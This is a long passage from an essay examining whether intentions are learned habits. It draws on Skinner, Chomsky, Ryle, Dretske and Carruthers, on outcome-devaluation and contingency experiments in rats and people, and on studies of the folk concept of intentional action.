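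Skinner argues that when we state a man's purpose, we are guessing which past events are responsible for his behaviour. A man walking down the street to post a letter could walk in exactly the same way for many other purposes, so his purpose seems to be something further about him, but Skinner denies that it is a property of the walking. On his account, a man who opens drawers, lifts magazines and says "I am looking for my glasses" means something like "When I have done this in the past, I have found my glasses." People have watched themselves for years, so they are often good at predicting what they will do, but they can be wrong about why. The man with the letter may post it at the end of the street and still take this walk mainly because he once met someone important to him on it.

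In a passage from *About Behaviorism, Chapter 4* (B. F. Skinner Foundation), Skinner answers the constant accusation that behaviourists cannot deal with purpose by saying that operant behaviour is "the very field of purpose and intention". A reflex, such as blinking at a puff of air, needs only a stimulus, whereas operant behaviour depends on its past consequences. *Explanation, Teleology, and Operant Behaviorism* (1976; put online by Cambridge University Press in 2022) finds limited support for Skinner's claim in the philosopher Charles Taylor's analysis of what we mean when we ascribe goals. In *Selection by consequences* (1981), Skinner describes human behaviour as a joint product of natural selection and reinforcement, so he did not think that people learn everything.

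The argument that a future event cannot cause present behaviour is easy to answer. Someone who says that a man is walking in order to post his letter need not think that the posting causes the walk. On Davidson's early theory, the cause is the man's present wish to post it, together with his present belief that walking this way will let him. Skinner can ask how the wish and the belief came to have this influence. If they got it from past consequences, Davidson's and Skinner's explanations are both true.

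Skinner's account of self-knowledge fits badly with how we treat mistakes. If "I am going to post this letter" were a prediction, a man who came home with the letter still in his pocket would merely have predicted wrongly. But we would say that he forgot to do what he meant to do. His mistake was in what he did, like that of Anscombe's shopper when his basket does not match his list.

It is also unclear which past behaviour counts as similar. By Wednesday morning, Ruth has had hundreds of pleasant mornings with coffee. That afternoon the doctor tells her to give it up. Suppose she makes none on Thursday, though her history with coffee has not changed. Skinner could say that following doctors' advice has also had good results before, and that this history outweighs the other. But if she had ignored the doctor, he could just as easily have said that the history with coffee was stronger. Unless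 someone can measure the strength of the two histories beforehand, his account fits whatever she does.

### Chomsky's review

The linguist Noam Chomsky made a similar complaint about *Verbal Behavior* (1957), the book in which Skinner extended operant conditioning to speech. In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959), Chomsky grants that "stimulus", "response" and "reinforcement" have fairly clear meanings when a rat presses a bar for food. But he argues that if Skinner applies these words to people literally, they cover almost nothing that people say, and if he applies them loosely, they only paraphrase the everyday vocabulary he wanted to improve on.

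For example, someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch". According to Skinner, subtle properties of the painting control this response. But she might have said that it clashed with the wallpaper or hung too low, and Skinner would then have had to say that some other property controlled her response. He could identify the stimulus only after hearing what she said, so he could not have used it to predict her words.

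Chomsky finds the same looseness in "reinforcement". Skinner says that people play the music they like because they find it reinforcing, and that readers who live centuries later may reinforce a writer. Here the reinforcer need not reach the person or even exist, as long as the person imagines it or hopes for it. Chomsky concludes that "X is reinforced by Y" is standing in for "X wants Y" or "X likes Y", and that "reinforcement" has "no explanatory force". This is a serious problem for the mechanism claim, because Skinner cannot use reinforcement to explain away wanting if "reinforcement" sometimes just means wanting.

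Taking the theory literally leads to odd results as well. Skinner says people give in to a threat because similar responses have, in the past, removed the danger of an injury that had followed such threats. Chomsky remarks that, on this account, nobody should respond properly to "Your money or your life" without "a past history of being killed". Skinner also tries to distinguish requests, commands and advice by what makes the listener comply, without mentioning what the speaker intends, but advice that nobody ever follows is still advice.

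The review's other main argument concerns new sentences. Newspaper readers understand many sentences unlike any they have seen, and they notice the misprints. Chomsky thinks that saying they generalise from familiar sentences explains nothing, because the new ones need not resemble the old ones in any simple way. He proposes that readers have internalised a grammar, a system of rules that generates sentences, and that human beings are specially designed to acquire one. Plans, like new sentences, combine familiar parts to suit an occasion. Ruth combined them this way when she set her alarm early to leave time for grinding. But the review's evidence is about grammar and does not show that people have a comparable system for making plans.

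Skinner published no detailed reply to Chomsky, but in 1970 the psychologist Kenneth MacCorquodale argued that *Verbal Behavior* offered a hypothesis about speech that still had to be tested, and that Chomsky had attacked it partly for doctrines Skinner did not hold. One of these was that a reinforcer must relieve a need such as hunger. Chomsky had cited monkeys that learned to tell objects apart when their only reward was half a minute of looking out of a window. This result is a problem for anyone who ties learning to bodily needs, but Skinner could count the view as a reinforcer.

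Critics could call that reply circular, since he would be calling the view a reinforcer only because the monkeys learned. The psychologist Paul Meehl had already suggested an answer in 1950. Once an experimenter finds that food strengthens lever-pressing, she can predict that it will also strengthen another action, such as pulling a chain, and that prediction could prove false. As for new sentences, Skinner had written in 1953 that reinforcement strengthens small elements of behaviour wherever they occur. A speaker could then put those elements together in combinations that had never been reinforced.

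Meehl's answer defends the concept of reinforcement in the laboratory, but it does not help with the writer and his future readers, whose reactions nobody can test on him in advance. The appeal to elements explains where the pieces of a new sentence come from, but not how a speaker arranges them to mean one thing rather than another. *The Case Against B. F. Skinner 45 years Later* (Virués-Ortega, 2006) reports that the many published replies have had minimal impact and that Chomsky has not answered them in detail. Their lack of influence does not show that they were wrong, but the central problem remains that the learning history still needs independent evidence.

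### Ryle on drill and training

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle also distrusted talk of hidden mental causes, but he thought that not everything people learn is habit. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he contrasts drill with training. A recruit learns to shoulder his rifle by repeating the movement until he can do it without thinking. A person learning to climb also repeats things, but her teacher uses criticism and examples to teach her to judge for herself. Ryle describes a mountaineer who crosses ice-covered rocks in the dark and a high wind, testing his footing, saving his strength and staying ready for emergencies. In a mere habit, each performance copies the last, whereas a skilled person keeps learning and adjusts each performance in light of earlier ones.

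The climber may owe all his skill to his teachers without repeating what they taught him. Ryle did not explain this by saying that the climber plans each step before taking it, because planning is itself something people do well or badly. If doing a thing intelligently always required planning it first, that planning would need earlier planning, and nobody could ever begin.

In Skinner's account of skill, reinforcement does more than produce copies. The environment reinforces slightly better versions of a movement and so changes its form. A passenger on a ship acquires "sea legs" as the moving deck reinforces a new way of walking, and loses them on land. This explains balance reasonably well, but it works less well for a climber who sees a loose rock above him and chooses another route. He may never have fallen, or seen anyone fall, from such a rock, in which case the consequence that supposedly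 controls his behaviour has never occurred. He changes course because of what he thinks would happen.

### Dretske on learning and reasons

The American philosopher Fred Dretske went further than Ryle, arguing in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that learning is what makes it possible to act for a reason. He wanted to explain how the meaning of a brain state could affect what a body does. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the meaning of the words she is singing makes no difference. If the brain state that represents the coffee tin moves Ruth's hand purely through its electrical and chemical properties, the fact that it is about coffee may be just as irrelevant.

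Dretske's solution depends on distinguishing two kinds of cause. If you press a switch and a lamp comes on, your pressing triggers the light, but the switch controls the lamp rather than the radiator because an electrician wired it that way. Dretske thought that learning plays the electrician's role in animals. For example, a rat's lever might yield food only while a light is on, and some state of the rat's brain might regularly occur when the light is on. Because the state goes with the light, presses during that state bring food, and this reward strengthens the link between the state and pressing. From then on, the state has the function of indicating the light. That it indicates the light helps explain why it now makes the rat press, so what the state is about has affected what the rat does.

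Dretske explains desire in a similar way. Wanting food is an internal condition in which food works as a reward, and through learning that condition comes to help produce actions that lead to food. Dretske contrasts learned behaviour with that of certain moths, which dive when they hear a bat's sonar. The moth has a state that indicates a bat, but its genes connected that state to diving before it had heard anything. On Dretske's view, what the state indicates does not explain why this particular moth dives, so the moth does not dive for a reason of its own. If he is right, being trained to do something does not rule out doing it for a reason, because only something that has learned can have reasons of this sort.

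Critics doubted that history could do so much. Davidson had imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing an exact physical copy of him. The copy would walk and talk just as he did, but on Dretske's view it would have no reasons for anything, because it had learned nothing. Many people find this hard to believe. Daniel Dennett argued that natural selection can also connect a state to a movement because of what the state indicates, which makes the difference between the moth and the rat less important than Dretske supposed. (Other philosophers build selection as well as learning into a theory of aboutness, called teleosemantics.)

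The account may also be too broad, since a rat that has only linked the light to pressing has a state with the right sort of history. Dretske can reply that a want must also help to cause the action. If the rat keeps pressing when it no longer wants food, the want is not helping to cause the pressing. So his theory explains how training could give an animal reasons, but we still need a test of whether it acted for a reason on a given occasion.

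### Carruthers on habit, skill and panic

Carruthers (2025), in *Illusions of Intentionality*, argues that people act for reasons much less often than they think. ("Intentionality" here means being done intentionally, not being about something.) He calls an action intentional if the agent selects it in light of her beliefs and desires. One of his examples closely resembles Ruth's Thursday. A person stumbles into the kitchen, and the sight of it sets off a familiar sequence of reaching for the pot, the grinder and the beans. Asked what she is doing, she says that she wanted coffee and knew that she had to grind the beans first. Carruthers holds that this is false, because she had no goal of making coffee in mind, even unconsciously. He thinks she arrived at this reason by interpreting her own behaviour with the faculty she uses to interpret other people.

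Carruthers thinks we notice such cases only when something goes wrong. For example, a man goes into the bathroom on a gloomy afternoon to get nail scissors, switches on the light and finds himself brushing his teeth. If Carruthers is right, Anscombe's question "Why?" is a poor guide to habit, since people will have a ready answer whether or not they acted for the reason they give. But this example doesn't show that every smooth routine lacks a goal, because the man's routine conflicted with what he wanted, and Ruth's routine on an ordinary morning doesn't conflict with what she wants.

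Carruthers's second example is a tennis player returning a serve. At over 125 miles an hour, the ball arrives in about half a second, which is hardly longer than it takes to become conscious of seeing something. A faster visual system guides the stroke, so the player is wrong if he says that he consciously saw the ball coming to his backhand and consciously decided to hit it across the court. This correction seems fair, but he had already decided to play the match and to try to return the serve. If he had agreed to let the next ball go by so that someone could measure its speed, his trained arm would presumably have stayed still. Ryle would add that the stroke is skilled because of how it adjusts to the ball, and that it needs no conscious decision just before it.

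The third example is a hiker who turns and runs when a bear appears. Carruthers explains that her brain appraises the danger and produces an urge to retreat, which she will act on unless something inhibits it. She may later say that she wanted to get to safety, but he denies that this is why she ran. His account is plausible for her first few steps. But if she then heads for her car and changes direction when she sees the path is blocked, the urge alone no longer explains her behaviour. Her panic is not good evidence for the mechanism claim either, since an urge to flee may depend little on training.

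Carruthers grants that people act for reasons while they are forming a habit. Suppose Ruth began making coffee every morning because she liked it, still likes it, and would stop if she no longer did. Whether she makes it intentionally on a morning when she is thinking about something else depends on how she would stop. If she would not even reach for the grinder once she no longer wanted coffee, her movements are goal-directed even when she is absent-minded, and Carruthers is wrong about her.

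But perhaps her hands would start grinding anyway and she would stop when she noticed. In this case the kitchen sets off the routine and Ruth keeps an eye on it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared this kind of control to that of a driver coasting downhill, who is satisfied with his speed and does not touch the controls, but still guides the car because he is ready to brake. Similarly, a tenant with a standing order pays her rent on purpose every month without thinking about it on the day. If she moves out and forgets to cancel the order, she does not mean to make the next payment. In the same way, Ruth means to make her ordinary Thursday coffee, but not a cup that she makes by mistake after the doctor's advice.

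Carruthers could reply that Ruth's readiness to stop concerns what she would do, whereas his claim concerns what caused her to grind the beans. By his definition, making the ordinary cup is still unintentional. That definition seems too narrow, because it ignores the standing decision that the routine carries out, and Bratman allows that a person can intend a general policy of this kind. Still, Carruthers has a good point about evidence, since Ruth would give the same explanation whether she was supervising the routine or making sense of it afterwards. Even if people act from habit very often, it does not follow that intentions are habits. His argument depends on contrasting habits with actions that people do select for reasons.

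### Repeating things on purpose

People also choose to repeat things. A pianist plays the same four bars forty times because she wants to be able to play them at a concert without thinking about them. She is trying to form a habit, though someone who watched only the fortieth repetition might think she already had one. James and Froese (2025), in *4E Cognition and the Intention-Action Gap*, argue that keeping up the learning and repetition that a new practice needs is itself an often overlooked skill. They distinguish an intention to go for a run tomorrow from an intention to become the kind of person who exercises regularly. Someone with the second intention has to shape her later behaviour, often by arranging her surroundings. If Ruth puts the grinder in a high cupboard and leaves tea beside the kettle, she is using what she knows about her habits to change them.

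Such efforts often fail. James and Froese cite research in which intentions led to no action about half the time. If intending to do something were just being strongly disposed to do it, a person could hardly intend to run every morning and be strongly disposed to stay in bed. Skinner could answer that saying "I intend to run" and running are separate pieces of behaviour with separate histories. He also thought that people's efforts to control themselves have causes in their past, like anything else. A teacher no doubt taught the pianist to practise, but she has never played this concert, and she chooses which bars to repeat, and when to stop, by thinking about what it will require.

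James and Froese go further and say that habits are more like grooves within which people improvise than like mechanical responses, and that rigidly automatic habits are disordered. They use "habit" broadly enough to include much of what Ryle called skill, so their view contradicts Carruthers less directly than it seems to. Their paper is conceptual and reports no new experiments. They also accept that the cue-and-response picture may be accurate where conditions are stable, as they usually are in one's own kitchen in the morning.

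### The genetic fallacy

Logicians call it the genetic fallacy to judge what something is like, or whether a belief is true, merely from how it came about. A woman may believe that seven eights are fifty-six because a teacher drilled her in it, but the belief is still true. She may only recite it when someone says "seven eights", or she may also use it to find a mistake in a bill, and the drilling does not determine which. Similarly, that Ruth learned to want coffee does not show how the wanting works now.

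Sometimes, though, an origin does determine what a thing is. A burn is sunburn only if the sun caused it, even if a lamp could produce one that looked the same. If Dretske is right, whether a creature acts for a reason also depends on origin, and it would be no fallacy to ask about the creature's history before deciding whether it has reasons. But he requires a history of learning, so it could not count against human intentions that they were learned.

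A behaviour's origin can also be evidence of what kind of behaviour it is, though not conclusive evidence. If a recruit has spent weeks practising one rifle movement in response to one command, we can reasonably expect him to make it when he hears the command, whatever the consequences. But if a child runs up close in front of him as the sergeant shouts, he may see that the rifle would hit her and keep still.

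## Laboratory tests that separate intended action from habit

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a rule for deciding when an animal acts intentionally, which they restated in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). The rule allows an intentional explanation of an animal's action only when there is experimental evidence that the action rests on a belief about what it will cause and a desire for that result. *GOALIATH*, a more recent theory of goal-directed behaviour, calls these the belief criterion and the desire criterion.

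Davidson's 1963 theory required a similar belief and desire, but Heyes and Dickinson do not also require language. They look at what an animal does when an experimenter changes the facts that its belief or desire should depend on. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) explains a rat pulling a lever and a scientist running an experiment in the same way. Each expects a certain result, food or data, and wants it. An animal that meets the criteria for both belief and desire acts for a reason, though it may have no plan.

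The experimenter tests the belief by changing the contingency, which is the difference that acting makes to the chance of the result. Suppose a rat has learned that pressing a lever brings food. The experimenter then changes the setup so that pressing stops the food and waiting brings it. If the rat pressed because it believed that pressing produced food, it should stop once it has experienced the change. The experimenter tests the desire with outcome devaluation, which leaves the contingency alone but makes the food less desirable, perhaps by letting the rat eat its fill beforehand. According to *The three principles of action*, a rat that presses out of habit will carry on in both cases. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains that the second test also depends on belief, because losing interest in food will make a rat press less only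 if it knows that pressing brings food.

### Allen and Bekoff's objection

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that no experiment can test a belief by itself. *How to read minds in behavior* (Bennett, 1991) had already described the difficulty. We can tell what an animal wants from its behaviour only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. If a rat keeps pressing the lever after a full meal, someone who believes the rat is rational can say that it still wants food. Allen and Bekoff also complained that the tests took too little account of a species' evolution and normal habitat.

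One of Allen and Bekoff's examples came from an experiment in which a food bowl moved away when a chick walked towards it and came nearer when the chick walked away. The chicks kept walking towards the bowl anyway, and still reached food about 30 per cent of the time. Allen and Bekoff suggested that this might have been enough to maintain a belief that approaching the bowl led to food.

Heyes and Dickinson accept that a single failed test proves nothing. For example, a researcher might train hungry rats to work for sugar water, then make them thirsty instead, and see no change in how hard they work. This would not show that the rats don't work for the sake of the sugar water, because rats adjust only if they have already drunk it while thirsty (an effect called incentive learning). But Heyes and Dickinson insist that some results must be able to count against attributing a belief to an animal,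 since otherwise we would have no grounds for denying that a sunflower turns because it wants to face the light.

Their reply about the chicks describes a pigeon that had taken to pecking at a small visual stimulus that regularly came before food. The experimenters then withheld the food on every trial in which the bird pecked. The pecking died away because food no longer followed the stimulus. Once the bird stopped pecking, food followed the stimulus again and the pecking returned. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If it had pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, the food it got when it did not peck should have weakened that belief, but instead it started the pecking again.

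Occasional success cannot explain this pattern, because the bird resumed pecking after the trials on which it had not pecked. But when any trained action persists after a change, the experimenter may still have failed to alter the belief or desire she was targeting. This possibility later became the main point of dispute about habits in people.

### Rats after short and long training

Adams and Dickinson developed the standard form of outcome devaluation with hungry rats that pressed a lever for food pellets. As de Wit and colleagues describe it, the experimenter trains the rats and then devalues the pellets away from the lever, either by offering the rats a large amount of them in the home cage or by pairing eating them with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The experimenter then returns the rats to the lever but gives them no food. If pressing still produced pellets,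 the rats could learn that it now leads to something unpleasant, and even a habit would fade.

After moderate training, rats pressed a lever less for a devalued food than for one they still wanted. Pressing had produced no pellets since the devaluation, so the rats must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that the pellets are now unwelcome. By the 1990 criteria, these rats acted on a belief and a desire. After extensive training, rats kept pressing for the devalued food. The lever and the cage seemed to trigger the pressing regardless of the outcome.

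Long training does not always have this effect on rats. A lever can deliver a reward after a certain number of presses, or it can reward the first press after a certain time has passed. Rats trained on the second schedule, where pressing faster earns little extra reward, are less sensitive to devaluation. Rats that learn with a choice between two responses stay goal-directed even after extensive training.

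### A stored value and a computed value

The learning rule for the rat and the lever, given earlier, shows why a trained action might outlast the wish for its result. Let Q be the value the rat has stored for pressing. After each press, Q becomes Q + 0.1(r − Q), where r is the reward. If Q starts at 0 and each pellet is worth 1, each reward closes a tenth of the gap between Q and 1, so after n rewards Q = 1 − 0.9ⁿ. Q is therefore about 0.65 after 10 rewards and 0.995 after 50.

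In another cage, the experimenter now makes the pellets worthless to the rat. The rat has not pressed the lever since, so the rule has not changed Q, which stays at 0.65 or 0.995. Q does not record that the reward was food, and nothing connects it to the rat's new distaste for pellets.

The rat could also work out the value of pressing when it sees the lever, by multiplying the chance that a press brings a pellet by what a pellet is worth to it now. If every press brings a pellet, the computed value is 1 × 1 = 1 before the devaluation and 1 × 0 = 0 immediately after it. Researchers call control by stored values "model-free" and control by computed values "model-based". Ceceli, Myers and Tricomi (2020) explain in *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* that model-free control relies only on the history of reward, while model-based control relies on a model of the surroundings.

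No pellets come during the test, so r is 0 and each press reduces the stored value by a tenth. Ten presses bring it down from 0.995 to 0.35. Pressing therefore declines even if the rat still wants the food, so experimenters compare a devalued food with one that has kept its value.

Devaluing the pellets does not change a stored value, whether the rat has had 10 rewards or 50. If stored values controlled pressing from the start, briefly trained rats would also have pressed for the unwanted pellets, only less vigorously. If computed values always controlled it, rats with long training would have stopped. In any theory that explains both results, training must change which value controls pressing, as well as how large the stored value is.

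The simplest way to model this is to let the strength of pressing be w times the computed value plus (1 − w) times the stored value, with w shrinking as training continues. If w is, for illustration, 0.9 after 10 rewards and 0.2 after 50, the strengths before devaluation are 0.97 and 0.996, so the two rats press almost equally. After devaluation, the strengths are 0.07 and 0.80. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan suggested in 2005 that w might shrink because the brain relies on whichever estimate is less uncertain, and the stored value is unreliable after a few rewards but becomes reliable after many.

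Older theories of habit don't involve stored values. They say that reward strengthens a direct link between a stimulus and a movement until, with enough repetition, the link takes over. They also predict that after long training an action will continue even when its outcome is no longer wanted. But *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* argues that nobody has a coherent theory of how the two systems work and interact. Evidence from people gives this criticism some support. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies that used a decision task to estimate how much each person relied on computed and on stored values. People who relied more on computed values adjusted better when an outcome lost its worth, as the theory predicts. How much they relied on stored values made no difference, although habits are supposed to consist of stored values.

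### Looking for the same effect in people

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that long training makes people's actions habitual too. People in a brain scanner saw abstract patterns. One pattern meant that pressing a certain key could earn M&Ms, and another meant that a different key could earn Fritos (corn chips). Sixteen people trained for one day and fifteen for three. Everyone then ate one of the two foods until it was no longer pleasant. In a test afterwards, the people with one day of training pressed less for the food they had just eaten, while those with three days kept pressing for it.

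Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues tried five times to show that more training makes people less sensitive to devaluation. The last column of the table gives the Bayes factor against this effect. A value of 4 means that the results are four times as probable if extra training makes no difference as they are if it does.

| Task | How one outcome lost its value | People | Shorter and longer training | Bayes factor |
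|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing pedals to avoid shocks to the wrists | Experimenters disconnected one wrist | 36 and 38 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | 1.8 |
| Pressing pedals to avoid loud noises | Experimenters removed one earpiece | 24, 24 and 24 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | 0.7 |
| Pressing keys to win coins | Some coins began to cost points | 43, each with both amounts | 32 or 160 trials per signal | 4.0 |
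| Tricomi's task, New York | People ate their fill of one snack | 33 and 31 | 1,897 or 8,642 presses on average | 4.0 |
| Tricomi's task, Amsterdam | People ate their fill of one snack | 24 and 27 | 2,105 or 11,407 presses on average | 3.7 |

The noise experiment gives very slight evidence for an effect, but its most heavily trained group was just as sensitive to devaluation as its least trained group. None of the factors is large enough to rule out an effect. Together, though, they make Tricomi's result look much less secure, especially because her groups were small.

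The training had worked, and people easily acted on the change. In the shock experiment, responses to the signal for the disconnected wrist fell by 74 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the other wrist. In Amsterdam, the experimenters added a faster test in which each pattern appeared 27 times, for less than a second each time. People pressed about 22 times for the snack they wanted and fewer than 3 times for the other.

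The Amsterdam group that trained for three days did agree more strongly that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to". So repetition may have made pressing feel more automatic without making people less responsive to its outcome. The person in Carruthers's example who absent-mindedly makes coffee might likewise not be thinking of coffee but still be ready to stop.

Eva Pool and colleagues repeated Tricomi's study at several sites without a scanner. Tricomi's participants had lain in a noisy scanner, however, and stress may weaken people's control over their habits, so Rani Gera and colleagues repeated the study in a scanner in 2023. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) reports that in both repeats, people trained briefly and people trained for longer reduced their pressing for the devalued food by similar amounts.

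### Habits within a day, or food still wanted

When Pool and Gera sorted participants by how much each had changed, they found that most people in both groups had hardly adjusted, and that a minority had produced the average fall. They concluded that one day of training is enough to create habits in this task, not that participants were acting on their goals. If so, further training would add little, which would explain why three days made no difference.

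Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think that the people who kept pressing still wanted the food. Participants knew they would not have to eat what they earned, so someone full of crisps at four o'clock might press for more to eat at nine. Smokers in another experiment kept working for cigarettes straight after smoking, apparently because they knew they would want one later. Some participants may also have stopped eating early, out of embarrassment or to finish the session sooner, and others may have pressed because they were bored.

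To avoid these problems, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money. They trained 55 students for one day and 52 for three, rewarding them with gold bars and diamonds that added to their pay. The students then read that a crisis had come and that acquiring one of the two, say gold, would now reduce their money. They tended to stop pressing for that reward, and again the amount of training made no clear difference to how much they adjusted.

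When the researchers sorted the students as Pool and Gera did, 71 fell into the group that adjusted strongly and only 36 into the group that adjusted less. Even those 36 mostly pressed less for the losing reward than for the other. A few of them never pressed for the losing reward during the test, but they were placed in this group because they had pressed so little in training that there was almost no change to measure. Strong adjustment was also more common after three days (40 of 52) than after one (31 of 55), the opposite of what a theory of growing habits predicts.

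Students who still rated the losing reward as fairly pleasant also tended to adjust less, with a correlation of 0.32 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). In the older data from Pool and Gera, people whose liking for the devalued food had fallen less also adjusted less, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.28. How much their hunger had fallen made no difference. Heyes and Dickinson had warned of this error with the thirsty rats, where an experimenter wrongly assumes that an animal's desire has changed.

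The correlations are modest, so failed devaluation may not explain every person who kept pressing. The study also had no comparison group that earned food and ate its fill, and telling people that gold now costs money may encourage them to think about what they are doing more than a full stomach does. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues argue that a valid test of habit must show habits growing with training, and that this task does not. This argument is weaker than their data, because someone who thinks habits can form within a day would reject the first premise. That person would still have to explain why most of the apparent habits vanished once the reward became a loss, and why longer training made them rarer.

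The other test, changing the contingency, has had a similar history. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 50, 57 and 147 students. One shape on a screen appeared in about four times as many training blocks as another. For both shapes, pressing a key brought coins 60 per cent of the time and waiting brought none. In the test, pressing still paid 60 per cent of the time but waiting paid 90 per cent, so every press lowered the chance of a reward.

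In the first experiment, students responded in about nine out of ten of the available moments during training, but in fewer than four out of ten during the test, with almost the same rate for both shapes. The second and third experiments showed no effect of extra training either. Participants who kept pressing tended to still believe that pressing produced the coins. They were wrong about the new arrangement, but pressing made sense given that belief. Apparent habits can therefore come from a desire the experimenter failed to remove in one kind of experiment, or a belief she failed to correct in the other.

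People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often do badly on devaluation tests. Some researchers have concluded that these patients form habits too easily, but a person who poorly understands an action's consequences may persist with it just as someone with strong habits would. In one study that de Wit and colleagues cite, the patients' failures were associated with poor knowledge of which action led to which result, and not with how well they had learned which response went with which signal.

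### Habits under time pressure

People acquire trained responses that can interfere with what they are trying to do. Robert Hardwick and colleagues showed this in 2019 by controlling how much time people had to prepare a movement. Participants learned to make four different responses to four symbols, either in a single session or over four days. The experimenters then switched the responses for two of the symbols and made people respond at set moments. When people had only 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, those who had trained for four days were more likely to make the old response. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues report that this effect of training disappeared when people had more time.

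David Luque and colleagues found a related effect after three days of training. Under time pressure, people slowed down more before giving the right response to a devalued reward if they had trained on it for longer. The extra delay disappeared when they had four seconds to respond. Yue Du and Adrian Haith have since argued that habit affects which response a person prepares more than whether she responds at all. On their view, Ruth would be more likely to reach for the grinder out of habit when she meant to make tea than when she meant to make nothing. This would also help explain why tests that ask people only to stop pressing a key have found so little evidence of habit.

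Hardwick's test differs from outcome devaluation because participants wanted to be correct both before and after the switch, and only the correct response changed. The result therefore shows that an old response can compete with a new one for a fraction of a second, but not that anyone pursued an outcome they no longer wanted.

A habit built in a few days may also be much weaker than an everyday habit, which one diary study suggests takes about two months to form. Ceceli and colleagues avoided this problem by testing a habit that people already had. Fifty students had to press a key at one colour of traffic light and hold back at another, with 400 milliseconds to respond. The half who saw green and red lights were better at holding back when red meant stop than when green did. For the other half, who saw blue and purple lights, it made no difference which colour meant stop.

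In two further experiments, the researchers tried to break this habit and found that telling people how well they were doing was not enough unless they were also paid for accuracy. This suggests that even strong, lifelong habits remain partly open to a person's reasons. But red may also mean "stop" to people, so some of the difficulty could come from understanding a confusing instruction rather than from a trained movement.

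### What is left of the mechanism claim

Most people who had pressed a key thousands of times for a reward stopped, or pressed much less, when it was clear to them that the reward had lost its value. They needed no practice at stopping, and in the money experiment a single message was enough to change their behavior. If human intentions worked as cue-triggered repetition, these people should have kept pressing, so the mechanism claim does not fit these results as a general account of intention.

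A weaker version of the claim better fits the results from Hardwick's hurried participants. Perhaps the cue always prepares the trained response, and something else holds it back when it no longer suits. But this version gives up most of the original claim, because whatever holds the response back must depend on what the person expects and wants. A defender could reply that people have also been trained to obey messages on screens, but she would have to say in advance which training will determine the response, as with Skinner's learning histories.

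Some psychologists doubt that cues drive behaviour even in habits. In *Associations do not energize behavior*, Eder and Dignath (2021) revisit Kurt Lewin's argument, made a century earlier, that a link between a stimulus and a response does not supply a motive to act. They conclude that Lewin was right and that a broad range of later theories supports his argument.

Learning may still provide everything that acting for a reason requires. De Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, argue that learned associations can fill the role of beliefs and desires. Thinking of a goal may bring to mind the action that has achieved it before, or thinking of an action may bring to mind its results, which the person then weighs against her needs. If this is right, a rat or a person could pass both tests using only associations. But these associations would link actions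 to outcomes, which is why behaviour could change as soon as an outcome did. The origin claim could therefore still be true, but the mechanism claim requires links that run straight from cues to movements.

These experiments do not explain what Ruth did on Thursday. The participants were looking at a screen and had little else to think about, while Ruth was thinking about a phone call. De Wit and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to add distractions or stress before habits will show in healthy people. None of these studies tested whether someone who had given up coffee would reach for the grinder while thinking about something else.

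### Key presses and life plans

A key press in these experiments takes a moment, earns a snack or a few cents, and resembles thousands of earlier presses. Someone who decides to move abroad to be near her sister may do so only once, so she has no trained response for a cue to trigger. Experiments that count repetitions therefore offer little evidence about how she made that decision or what keeps her committed to it.

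An animal can pass a devaluation test without having a plan in Bratman's sense. A rat that stops pressing a lever for spoiled pellets shows that it acts for a reason, but not that it decided in the morning to press the lever in the afternoon.

Acting on a plan can look like habit. When Ruth went out for coffee beans on Sunday evening, she may not have wanted coffee. If an experimenter had given her all the coffee she wanted beforehand, she would still have bought the beans, and a devaluation test based only on her present appetite would have counted the purchase as a habit. Similarly, a medical student may lose all desire to be a doctor for a month and still attend every lecture. She may be going out of habit, or she may be keeping to a decision she made when she could think more calmly.

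An experimenter cannot suddenly make a person's career worthless and then watch what she does before she experiences any consequences. The studies did rely on participants carrying out somewhat longer-term intentions, but nobody tested those. Participants in New York, paid ten dollars an hour, had to fast for six hours before each session, and those in the group with longer training had to come back hungry on three days in a row.

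## Surveys and diaries of everyday action

Psychologists study everyday actions such as drinking coffee, commuting and exercising mostly by asking people what they did and whether they meant to do it. The answers depend partly on what people think "meaning to" do something involves, which psychologists have also studied.

### What people call intentional

In 1997 Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe tested whether ordinary people share a concept of intentional action. They first asked people to rate how intentional various behaviours were. The ratings agreed closely, whether or not people were given a definition, so people seem to have already had the concept. Malle and Knobe then asked people what it means to do something intentionally. People mentioned a desire for an outcome, a belief that the action will lead to it, an intention to perform the action, and awareness of performing it. When they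 judged particular cases, they also required skill. For example, a beginner who wants to hit the bull's-eye at darts and does so by luck has not hit it intentionally.

This list combines ideas that philosophers have treated separately. Desire and belief are the two parts of Davidson's 1963 theory, awareness is close to what Anscombe required, and Bratman argued that an intention is more than a desire. The list doesn't include how a person acquired her desire, so under the ordinary concept Ruth can make coffee intentionally even if she learned to want it.

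Chandrashekar, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, repeated the rating study with 46 people and then with 817. People again agreed closely, whether or not they were given a definition. They also rated behaviour as more intentional when they took the perspective of the person acting than when they took an observer's. This is a reason for caution about diaries, which only the person acting can fill in.

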